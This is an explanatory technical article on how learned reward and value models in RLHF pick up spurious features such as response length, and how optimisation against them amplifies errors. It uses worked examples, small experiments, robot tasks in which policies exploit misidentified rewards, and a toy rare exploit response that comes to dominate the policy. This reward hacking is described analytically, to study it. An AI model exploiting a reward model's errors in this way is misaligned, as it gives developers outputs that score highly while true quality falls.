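# Which features learned reward and value models rely on, and what optimisation does to them

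## Reward models, value models and the two stages at which features are selected

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to another AI system's output, usually a text written in answer to a prompt. Developers train it on preference pairs, in which a person, or sometimes another model, has compared two responses to the same prompt and marked the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. The score then serves as the training signal for the policy, the model that writes the responses. A value model, also called a critic, predicts how much reward will follow from an unfinished text, a half-played game or a partial solution.

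Training a policy against such a score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness, which people recognise more easily than they can define. But a preference pair records only which response won, not why. The two responses may have differed in correctness, tone, layout and length all at once, so many different scoring rules fit the same data. If longer responses won somewhat more often, a reward model trained on that data may learn to score long responses higher, and a policy trained to score well may then write longer responses, whether or not the extra words help.

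### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a long list of numbers called its hidden state. They replace the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that maps the hidden state at the last token to a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model made by adding one linear layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers made only one pass through the preference data because longer training gave worse results. In a far smaller experiment, *OR Else* (2026) froze a language model of about a billion parameters and trained only the scoring layer, on 8,000 pairs. Freezing limits the score to properties that the language model already represents, whereas full training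 can also change the representation.

The training objective comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It supposes that every response has a strength and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference in strength:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as it can, which comes to minimising, on average over the pairs,

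loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ).

When the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the chosen response leads by two points, the loss drops to 0.127. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.127, so pairs in the wrong order affect the weights most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

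The loss has no term for why a response was chosen. In the simplest version of the length example, every pair contains one long response and one short one, and the long one is preferred 60% of the time. (*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a range of 56–63% for open preference datasets.) A score that depends only on length reaches its lowest loss when long responses score log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, higher than short ones. This reduces the average loss from 0.693 to 0.673. Gradient descent moves the weights towards this small improvement unless another feature already accounts for the same choices.

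### What a value model predicts

In general a value model estimates the sum of the rewards still to come from a given state. For a language model that receives a single reward at the end of its response, this reduces to

V(x, prefix) = the expected value of r(x, y), given the prompt and the text so far,

where the average runs over all the ways in which the current policy might continue. The reward model judges a finished response and takes no account of who wrote it. A value depends on the writer. Imagine a response that begins "There are seven reasons for this". Under a reward that rises with length, an accurate value model rates that opening highly before a single reason has appeared. If the policy had a habit of breaking off after the first reason, the correct value would be lower, although neither the text nor the reward model had changed.

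Reward models and value models also learn from different data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reward models as trained on comparisons and value models as trained by regression, on targets that usually come from the current policy's own attempts and shift as the policy changes. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, uses the value as a baseline and makes a token more probable when the outcome is better than predicted. An outcome reward model predicts at every token whether a solution will end in a correct answer. Its labels are fixed in advance, like a reward model's, but it forecasts eventual success, so it belongs with the value models despite its name.

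An ordinary reward model works poorly as a value model because it judges unfinished responses badly. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models from seven base models. They picked the better response in 84–94% of held-out pairs when scoring complete responses, but in only 48–60% when scoring at the halfway point, which is close to chance. Nikulkov then added two penalties that pull each intermediate score towards the later ones. This raised mid-response accuracy to as much as 88.9% and changed accuracy on complete responses little, so one network can serve as both reward model and value model if it is trained for both. However, the penalties use the reward model's own final score as their target, so a value model built this way predicts the learned reward, including any biases in it.

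### Training a policy against the score

The standard objective for the policy π is to maximise

the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over π's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), and it is zero when the two coincide. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the texts on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the penalty the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures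 human preferences perfectly.

With the penalty, the optimum has an exact form:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its score, then divides by a constant for each prompt so that the probabilities add up to one. In the length example, the fitted gap of 0.41 came from odds of 3 to 2 in the data, so the optimum multiplies the original odds of the long response by 1.5 to the power 1/β. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of length in RLHF, sets β to 0.04, which gives a factor of about 25,000. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, so this figure indicates the direction of the change more than its actual size, but a mild tendency among annotators can still become nearly a rule for the policy.

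Both the size and the order of the scores matter here. Multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models that rank all responses identically can therefore produce different policies. Held-out accuracy on preference pairs measures only the order of the scores.

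Rafailov and colleagues also inverted the formula to express the reward in terms of the optimal policy. Because the optimal policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, developers can fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, with β · log(π/π₀) as an implicit reward. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model, but the pairs still don't show why one response was preferred.

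Best-of-n sampling applies optimisation pressure without further training. The policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) computes the divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. This formula can overstate the divergence. If a policy writes long and short responses equally often, best-of-16 under the length-only score returns a short one only when all 16 draws are short, about once in 65,000 tries, but the true divergence is only about 0.69. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) works through a case with the same arithmetic, where the exact value never exceeds log 2 while the formula grows without limit. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025)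 accordingly cites the formula as an upper bound.

KL divergence and sample count are the usual measures of optimisation pressure, or how hard a procedure pushes towards high scores, but there is no simple conversion between them. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it (to the point where true quality falls while the learned score keeps rising). They advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

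### Represented, relied on, exploited

A feature is any property of a prompt or response that a score can depend on, such as length, correctness or agreement with the user. An intended feature is one that the people who set up the training wanted to reward. A spurious feature predicts the training labels but is not what they were meant to track. Lamparth and colleagues give a formal version, in which a feature is spurious on a given distribution of responses if the expected true reward does not vary with it once the prompt and every other feature on a list are held fixed. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on both the list and the distribution. For example, a longer answer may well contain more information, as Singhal and colleagues grant. If the list includes a good measure of information, the remaining differences in length are mostly padding, but without such a measure,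 length may count as relevant.

Three claims about a feature are easy to run together, and they need different evidence.

A network *represents* a feature when someone can read the feature off its internal activations. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a direction in the activations that tracks a chosen property. A reward model may well represent the length of a response, because that information was useful to its language model in many ways, but still give length no weight in the score. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that takes three integers. One of its internal units holds the sum of two of them, and a probe reads that sum perfectly, but the output weights multiply the unit by zero, so the unit has no effect on the output.

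A score *relies on* a feature if changing only that feature changes the score. One can test this by editing the response, for example by padding it, or by deleting the feature's representation inside the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from language models' representations and measured how much prediction worsened. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts, the accuracy of ordinary probes did not correlate with how much a property mattered to the task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues that unchanged performance after a deletion shows the model can do without the property, but a drop does not establish that the property was important. The deletion may have damaged something else, so the amnesic experiments included a control that removed the same number of directions at random.

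A policy *exploits* a feature when optimisation against the score changes how much of that feature its outputs have, because the change raises the score. Singhal and colleagues saw this with length on WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. Responses grew from 100 to 230 tokens on average, and only 2% of the gain in score remained when they compared responses of similar length. A policy may exploit a feature less than this even when the reward model relies on it. On a set of technical questions, the score also correlated with length, but more than half of the gain came from other features. Singhal and colleagues suggest that these responses were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

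### The two selections

The first selection happens in training, which picks out some of the features that would fit the preference pairs and gives each a weight. Wang and colleagues treat a biased reward model as a product of both the data and the learning process. The length example supports this view, because the data made length predictive, but a different learner might have fit the same choices using content.

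Optimisation then selects among the features that training has left in the score. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) write the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, which they assume are statistically independent. The exponential in the optimum turns that sum into a product, so each concept multiplies the odds of a response by its own factor. Intended and spurious features enter the product in the same way, but they differ in how much they add to the score and how much the policy must diverge from its starting point to change them. Increasing length requires little divergence, because a language model already assigns a fair amount of probability to long responses. Producing correct solutions to a hard problem requires a lot if the starting policy almost never writes one. Two features with equal weight in the score can therefore change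 by very different amounts during optimisation, with the one that requires less divergence changing more.

Optimisation also selects among the reward model's errors. The reward model extrapolates when it scores kinds of text that were absent from its preference pairs, and it scores some too high and others too low. Searching many responses for the highest score disproportionately selects those scored too high. Nobody would have found these errors by inspecting the training data, because the texts did not exist until the policy produced them.

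### Natural and gerrymandered categories

The groupings that a score picks out also differ in kind. Some are natural categories, which have short descriptions and support many predictions, so different learners tend to find them. For example, "contains an arithmetic error" describes a group in four words. If a solution belongs to that group, we can predict that a calculator will give a different result, that a second solver probably will too, and that anything based on the calculation will also be wrong.

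A gerrymandered category, named after electoral districts with contorted borders, has a boundary that follows accidents of the training data or the scorer and can't be described briefly without referring to them. Suppose that a reward model overrates responses of more than 300 tokens that don't open with a table, as well as short responses that contain the word "crucially". The only way to describe this group is to list its parts. A reward model trained on a fresh sample of pairs would probably have a different list.

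A reward model can rely on a natural category that its designers did not intend. Length, for example, is about as simple to describe as a feature can be, but it is spurious wherever padding raises the score. Its simplicity helps people who want to repair the model, because they can name length, measure it and subtract its contribution. With a gerrymandered category, they would first have to find the boundary.

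### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show which solutions a training procedure favours, under assumptions that real networks may not meet. Statistics on preference data identify the features that could have lowered the loss, but not which of them a given reward model learned to use. Behavioural tests change one property of a response and measure the change in score, which establishes reliance for the kinds of text tested. Probes and sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features from a large learned dictionary) find representations, but establishing reliance on them requires intervening on the activations. Testing for exploitation requires optimising a policy and examining what it writes, and the result holds for that policy, that score and that amount of optimisation pressure. Production incidents involve real users and full-scale training, but their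 causes are harder to isolate because companies change many things between releases. Testing whether a category is natural requires comparing separately trained reward models, because the question concerns several learners.

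## How training chooses among features that fit the same data: theory and small experiments

Preference pairs never completely determine a reward model. Some differences between models that fit the same pairs are harmless, such as a constant added to every score for a prompt, which changes neither the comparisons nor the optimal policy. The other differences are in which features the score depends on, and these affect the policy.

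Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of two features, with weight a on the intended feature and weight b on length. In every training pair, the chosen response leads on the intended feature, and its lead on length is exactly five times as large. The pairs then determine only the sum a + 5b. A reward with a = 5 and b = 0 makes the same prediction for every pair as one with a = 0 and b = 1, and more pairs of this sort would not distinguish them. The two rewards would score a long, bad response differently, but the data contains no such response. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that many rewards explain the same preferences whatever the sample size, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

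Real features are rarely so perfectly correlated, and pairs in which they disagree carry information. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) conclude that one generally can't recover the intended factors from the data without further assumptions. Their positive result relies on several annotators, each of whom judges by some subset of the underlying factors, and it recovers the factors that all of them share. These are the intended factors only if every annotator uses all the intended factors and no spurious factor is common to everyone. If all the annotators favour long answers, for example, length will be mistaken for an intended factor.

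The particular score that training arrives at depends on how well each feature predicts the choices, how much it varies between the two responses, how easily the network can compute it, and when training stops.

### Two features and one set of pairs

A small example separates most of these influences. In every pair, the chosen response is better by 0.2 on the intended feature. The two responses also differ by 1 in length, and the chosen one is longer in 60% of pairs. The intended feature therefore predicts every choice, while length predicts little better than chance, but the difference in length is five times as large.

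Call the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one the margin. For each pair, gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss changes the weights in proportion to

σ(−margin) × (features of chosen − features of rejected).

Both weights start at zero, so every margin is zero, σ(0) is one half, and the average update to each weight is half the mean difference in its feature. The intended feature has a mean difference of 0.2, so its weight increases by 0.1. The mean difference in length is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so its weight also increases by 0.1. The first update can be the same for a small, perfectly reliable feature and a large, unreliable one because the mean difference combines size and reliability in a single number.

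With a step size of 1, the weights then develop as follows.

| Updates | Intended weight | Length weight | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 60% |
| 13 | 1.19 | 0.36 | 60% |
| 21 | 1.85 | 0.35 | 100% |
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.26 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 18 | 0.21 | 100% |

For about the first 20 updates, the longer response scores higher in every pair. Pairs in which the chosen response is shorter therefore have negative margins, and each affects the weights more than a pair with a positive margin. These pairs first stop the length weight from growing and then shrink it. The intended weight keeps growing because it can satisfy every pair, and increasing it always lowers the loss slightly.

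This process converges to the maximum-margin solution, the direction of the weights that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given overall size. Here the smallest margin is 0.2a − |b|. Any weight on length reduces it, so the maximum-margin solution gives length no weight. As Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Rich and the Simple*, earlier work proved that gradient descent on a linear model converges to this direction whenever some set of weights orders all the data correctly. Adam, the optimiser that most developers use for language models, converges to a version that measures the size of the weights by the largest one, which in this example also gives length no weight.

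The theorem, however, concerns the proportions between the weights. The intended weight grows without limit, while the length weight settles near 0.20, half of what it would be if length were the only feature. The longer of two equally good responses therefore still scores higher. With β at 0.04, the value in Singhal and colleagues' study, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the longer response by about 160. If developers rescale the scores to a fixed spread before training the policy, the length weight matters less as the intended weight grows.

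The stopping point of training therefore affects which feature a reward model relies on. With the same data and loss, a reward model stopped after 13 updates orders pairs by length, while one stopped after 1,000 orders them by quality. Developers can still have good reasons to stop early, as with the single pass through the data in *Nemotron-Cascade*.

When two features predict equally well, training puts most of the weight on the one that varies more. If length favoured the chosen response in every pair, longer training would not change this. Each update would change the intended feature's weight by 0.2 for every 1 it changed length's weight, and the maximum-margin solution would have the same ratio. The intended feature would then add 0.04 to the margin for every point that length added.

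### Errors in the labels

The effect of annotators' mistakes depends on which mistakes they make. Suppose first that they pick the worse response in a random 10% of pairs. The first update then adds 0.08 to each feature's weight instead of 0.1. But the loss now has its minimum at finite weights, because an extremely confident score would incur a large loss on the wrong labels. Annotators pick the better response 90% of the time whatever its length, and the score can reproduce this exactly with an intended weight of 11 and a length weight of zero, so random errors remove even the residue of 0.20.

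Now suppose that annotators' errors favour length, so that they choose wrongly in 10% of pairs when the better response is longer and in 30% when it is shorter. The loss is lowest with an intended weight of about 7.6 and a length weight of about 0.67, and neither more training nor more data from the same annotators changes these weights. The score still ranks the better response first in every pair in the data, since 0.2 × 7.6 is more than 0.67. But a response that is better by 0.2 scores lower than one that is more than 2.25 units longer. No pair in the data has a length gap above 1, so testing on similar pairs would not reveal this error.

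Random errors were harmless in the first case partly because the intended difference was the same in every pair. Suppose it is instead 0.2 in half of the pairs and 0.6 in the other half, with 10% random errors as before and length favouring the better response in 60% of pairs. The minimum now has an intended weight of about 5.05 and a length weight of about 0.095. A score linear in quality predicts more certain choices when the difference is larger, but these annotators are right 90% of the time in both halves. The best-fitting intended weight therefore gives the better response less than a 90% chance when the difference is small, and the length weight makes up part of the shortfall. So errors unrelated to length can still give length a lasting weight if the form of the score doesn't match how people choose.

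### Features that a network computes easily

In the example, both features are given as numbers. A neural network has to compute its features from text or pixels, and some take far more computation than others. This became a central topic in research on image classifiers several years before anyone studied it in reward models.

Shah and colleagues (2020) built synthetic datasets with a simple feature and a complex one. A straight boundary could separate the classes using the simple feature, while the complex feature required a boundary with several bends. According to Vasudeva and colleagues, two-layer networks relied heavily on the simple feature even when it predicted no better than the complex one, or slightly worse, a tendency called simplicity bias. Kalimeris and colleagues had reported in 2019 that networks begin with predictions close to those of the best linear model and add complexity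 later. Shah and colleagues' networks often did not add this complexity, even after training had converged.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) gave an explanation called gradient starvation, which follows from the update rule above. Each pair affects the weights in proportion to σ(−margin). If a network has used an easy feature to reach a margin of 4 on some pair, this factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018. A harder feature that starts to develop then gets about one twenty-eighth of the update from that pair that it would have had at the start. The harder feature may predict the labels perfectly and still hardly develop, because the easy one has already removed most of the error that would have driven its learning. Pairs on which the two features disagree keep small or negative margins, so they continue to train the harder feature, and starvation is worst where such pairs are rare.

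Hermann and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity, or how well it forecasts the label, from its availability, or how readily a network can extract and use it. Earlier discussions often mixed the two. The researchers varied these properties independently in synthetic data and found that networks favoured more available features, even at some loss of predictivity. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In the length example, the size of the difference acts as a simple form of availability.

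These explanations concern classifiers trained on labelled examples, usually with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch. Later experiments have shown that some of the behaviour first attributed to neural networks themselves comes from the optimiser.

### How the optimiser changes the outcome

Adam divides the update to each weight by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been, so its first step depends only on the sign of each gradient. If the difference in the intended feature in the length example were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the first step of plain gradient descent would give length ten times as much weight as the intended feature, while Adam's first step would give them equal weight.

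Vasudeva and colleagues compared gradient descent with Adam in networks with a hidden layer. In their theoretical case, the data form three clusters and the best boundary between the two classes is bent. They proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary, which uses only one of the two informative dimensions, while a simplified Adam without momentum learns a bent boundary that uses both.

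In another experiment, a two-layer network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos. In the training images, every zero had a small red patch in the corner and every one or two had a green patch, so the network could classify them by colour alone. At test time, the colours were swapped. The network trained with SGD scored 66.6%, compared with 86% for the one trained with Adam. The SGD network also agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

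Another test used composite images with a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues report that accuracy on the combination of digit and vehicle that each network classified worst was 0.8% for SGD and 14.2% for Adam, so both networks relied mostly on the digit. When the researchers refitted only the final layer, on data in which the digit no longer helped, accuracy rose to 71.0% and 84.7%. The SGD network had therefore represented the vehicle fairly well while barely relying on it, and a probe would have found the vehicle in both networks.

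Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue against concluding from results like these that SGD's simplicity bias is harmful and that newer optimisers correct it. Muon is a recent optimiser that DeepSeek, among others, has used to train a large language model. It treats each layer's update as a matrix and makes all the independent directions in that matrix equally large. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and the weaker ones afterwards, whereas a simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate.

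In one experiment, researchers added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a different position for each digit, so that both the pixel and the handwriting identified the label. They trained convolutional networks on these images and tested them on digits without the pixel. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright. They explain that SGD learns the stronger feature first, while Muon learns both together. SGD therefore spends a long time learning the handwriting alone when the pixel is faint, but if the pixel is bright enough to be the stronger feature, SGD learns it first and Muon does better.

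The comparison measures each network at the point in training when it did best on the clean digits, which a developer without such a test set could not identify. Still, on images whose pixel pointed to the wrong digit, the final SGD network mostly predicted the handwritten digit, while the final Muon network, trained on identical data, mostly predicted the digit indicated by the pixel. Dragutinović and colleagues also report that SGD could outperform Adam in this setting, which seems to contradict the result with coloured patches. The two results may be compatible, since a solid patch of colour is a strong feature and would fall at the end of the range where SGD does badly, but nobody has tested this by varying the patch in the same way.

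SGD also did better in an experiment where small transformers learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with SGD then handled steps of −2, which it had never seen, almost as well as steps of 2. The one trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2, apparently because it had learned each step size separately. Learning one pattern at a time can therefore favour a general rule over a collection of special cases. These experiments show that the data alone isn't enough to predict which feature a model will rely on. They all used small models and artificial tasks, though, so they aren't a sound basis for choosing a reward model's optimiser.

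### Spurious weight in preference learning

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out the theory for preference pairs. They analyse DPO for a policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. In that case DPO is logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and rejected responses, so the same algebra applies to a reward model with a linear score. They assume that people's true preferences depend only on the intended features, which they call causal. As long as the margins are small, training comes to rest where

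Σθ = (2/β) μ.

Here θ is the change in the weights, μ is the mean difference in each feature, and Σ is the matrix of average products of the differences for each pair of features.

A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. Under *mean spurious bias*, the chosen responses contain more of the feature on average, so its entry in μ isn't zero and training adds weight to it from the first step. Under *correlation leakage*, the spurious difference tends to accompany an intended one, so the spurious feature gains some of the weight due to the intended feature. This can happen even if chosen and rejected responses contain equal amounts of the spurious feature on average. Moya and colleagues prove that when either condition holds, the spurious weight is nonzero except in special cases where the contributions to it cancel.

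The length example is one of those special cases. With β = 1, the equation gives the intended feature a weight of 10 and length a weight of exactly zero, because the intended weight alone gives every pair the same margin. With intended differences of 0.2 and 0.6 and no labelling errors, it gives the intended feature 3.97 and length 0.083. There is a broader exception when annotators choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with strengths that are a weighted sum of the intended features alone. The true weights then minimise the expected loss, so the spurious weight disappears with unlimited data and full training. Lasting reliance on a spurious feature therefore requires some mismatch between how people choose and the form of the score. Such a mismatch probably exists for real annotators, but the theorem doesn't give its size.

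The assumption of small margins is also restrictive. In the length example, the predicted resting point has a margin of 2, well outside the range where the approximation holds. Moya and colleagues found that their formula matched trained linear models while margins stayed small, and that adding a correction restored the match for larger margins.

In theory, collecting more pairs from the same source makes the estimate of the weights more precise but doesn't change the weights that training converges to. The weight on spurious features does no harm while the old correlations persist, but it causes errors once they change. To test this beyond linear models, Moya and colleagues mixed intended and spurious features through a random nonlinear function and trained a small network on the result. When they reversed the spurious correlation, accuracy fell to about 25%, well below chance. The team's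 summary, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, reports that accuracy stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as building age and lobby size were irrelevant. In the training data, the irrelevant details had a correlation of 0.99 with true quality. Accuracy was 92% on pairs like those in training, 74% when the irrelevant details varied independently of quality, and 64% when they pointed to the worse hotel. A model that relied only on the irrelevant details would have scored below 50% in the last case, so this one had also learned something about the relevant features. It had little chance to learn more, because the irrelevant details disagreed with true quality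 in very few training pairs. The correlation is unlikely to be so high in preference data collected from people.

Ordinary preference data also lacks tied pairs, which would constrain the spurious weight directly. In a tied pair, the two responses are equally good but differ in, say, length. An ordinary pair requires only that one score exceed the other, which many combinations of weights achieve, but a tie requires equal scores, so if only length differs, length must have no weight. When the label on each tie is random, ties add nothing to the mean difference μ, but they add to the entry for length in Σ, which raises the loss for a given length weight. In the example with differences of 0.2 and 0.6, one tie for every ordinary pair would halve the length weight from 0.083 to 0.041 and leave the intended weight almost unchanged. Moya and colleagues propose adding such ties as a remedy. Moya,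 Matlia and colleagues (2026) show in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has an effect only while the model scores its two responses differently.

### Accurate rewards that produce poor policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) followed the process from preference pairs to a trained policy. They used simulated tasks with a known true reward, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy to produce good and bad attempts, labelled 52,326 pairs of attempts by the true reward, and trained a small network on them with Adam. They then optimised one policy against the learned reward and another against the true one.

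| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy higher than the successful one, so weak reinforcement learning could not explain the gap.

The reaching arm folded itself up and spun. Fast movement had a slight positive correlation with the true reward in the training data, so the learned reward gave it a small positive weight. Spinning took the speed far beyond anything in the data, so it outweighed everything else despite its small weight. In the length example with biased errors, a weight likewise causes no mistakes within the training range but dominates outside it.

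In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the network learned the signed difference in their positions. The two agree when the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in nearly all the recorded attempts. Under the learned reward, a spoon behind the patient's head scores better than one at the mouth. Checking only which inputs the reward used would not have revealed the error, because the network used the right feature in the wrong form.

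Tien and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time. Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy, which did worse the more of these inputs remained. Removing them didn't help with feeding, where the reward depended on the misleading input. Larger reward networks did not reliably help either.

Ease of computation mattered in the scratching task. Whether a scratch counts depends on contact, force and movement since the last contact. The network received all this information but didn't learn to combine it, even with more data and capacity. When the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch, performance rose sharply. This fits the account of availability from image classifiers, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

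Leaving information out of the reward network's input did similar damage. In a version of the feeding task where the network had no information about the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network had that information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food in its own input, so the missing information harmed reward learning much more than behaviour learning.

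Noisy labels made the policies worse, even though the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. For two of the four types of noise, accuracy was at least as good as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others that had learned from less data and reached 98.5%. Compared with rewards learned from clean labels, those learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the attempts used for training but further from it on the states that the policies later visited.

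Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so they contain the same correlations, and the different features that fit the training data can fit them too. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence about which features a reward model uses. The experiments used small networks that read a handful of sensor values, whereas a language model already has many learned representations, so the success rates don't carry over to RLHF. However, the true reward was available throughout, so there was none of the usual uncertainty about what the labels meant.

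Even a perfect reward would leave some of this problem in place. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so agents could learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. The ambiguity arose in training the policy, with no learned reward involved. Tien and colleagues also tried to keep their policies close to the training data by adding a divergence penalty, but the policies exploited the combined objective too and performed even worse.

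## What strong optimisation against a learned reward selects

In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, speed came to dominate the policy's behaviour because the policy could increase it far beyond the range in the training data. A feature can also come to dominate within the range of what the starting policy writes, if it marks a rare response that the learned reward badly overrates.

### A rare response that takes over

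Suppose that a policy can give three responses to a prompt.

| Response | Base probability | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good answer | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |
| B, a poor answer | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C, a rare exploit | 0.02 | 3 | 0 |

This reward model does very well on the usual test, correctly ordering 96% of the pairs of responses from the starting policy that differ in quality. Its accuracy is this high because nearly all of these pairs compare A with B, so whatever feature makes C score 3 hardly affects the result.

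The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies each base probability by exp(score/β). With β = 1, the factors are about 2.7 for A, 1.2 for B and 20 for C. With β = 0.25, they are 55, 2.2 and 163,000. Only A has any true quality, so expected true quality equals the probability of A.

| β | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average score | Expected true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
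| Starting policy | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1.23 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 2.25 | 0.29 | 1.99 |
| 0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 0.01 | 3.83 |

As β falls, a response becomes more likely while its score is above the policy's current average, and less likely once the average exceeds its score. At first A gains probability at B's expense. A stops gaining when the average reaches 1, at a β of about 1.23, and its probability then falls as C raises the average further. At that β, C still has a probability of only 12%, so someone who read ten responses would expect to find about one exploit.

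The reward model's error about C is the same size throughout. At the start, C contributes 0.06 to an average score of 0.65, and at β = 0.25 it contributes nearly all of an average score of 2.98. If C did not exist, the same optimisation pressure would give A a probability of 96%. A developer who removed C would get that benefit only if no other overrated response took its place. Such a replacement is known as bias substitution.

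Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes this reweighting as exponential tilting. In his model, tilting improves welfare when the reward matches a stable objective, but can amplify the error when it doesn't. Some papers define β the other way round, so that a larger β means more optimisation pressure, as in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

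The reward model's accuracy also changes, even though its weights stay fixed. Among pairs from the policy trained at β = 0.25 that differ in quality, it ranks about 0.03% correctly, because nearly all of these pairs now compare A with C. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a related problem in a visual reward model for robots, where evaluation hid the model's errors on the cases that optimisation made more common.

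### Kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Each mechanism selects for a different kind of feature.

*Regressional* Goodhart is selection on noise. Suppose the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-scoring of 16 responses then scores about 2.5 above the mean, but its true quality is only about 1.25 above the mean. Gao and colleagues show that, for normal distributions, the share of the score gain that reflects true quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. Optimisation therefore favours the features that the reward model measures most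 erratically, since these produce a large part of the unusually high scores. True quality rises less than the score, but it never falls as a result. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can discount a high score in advance.

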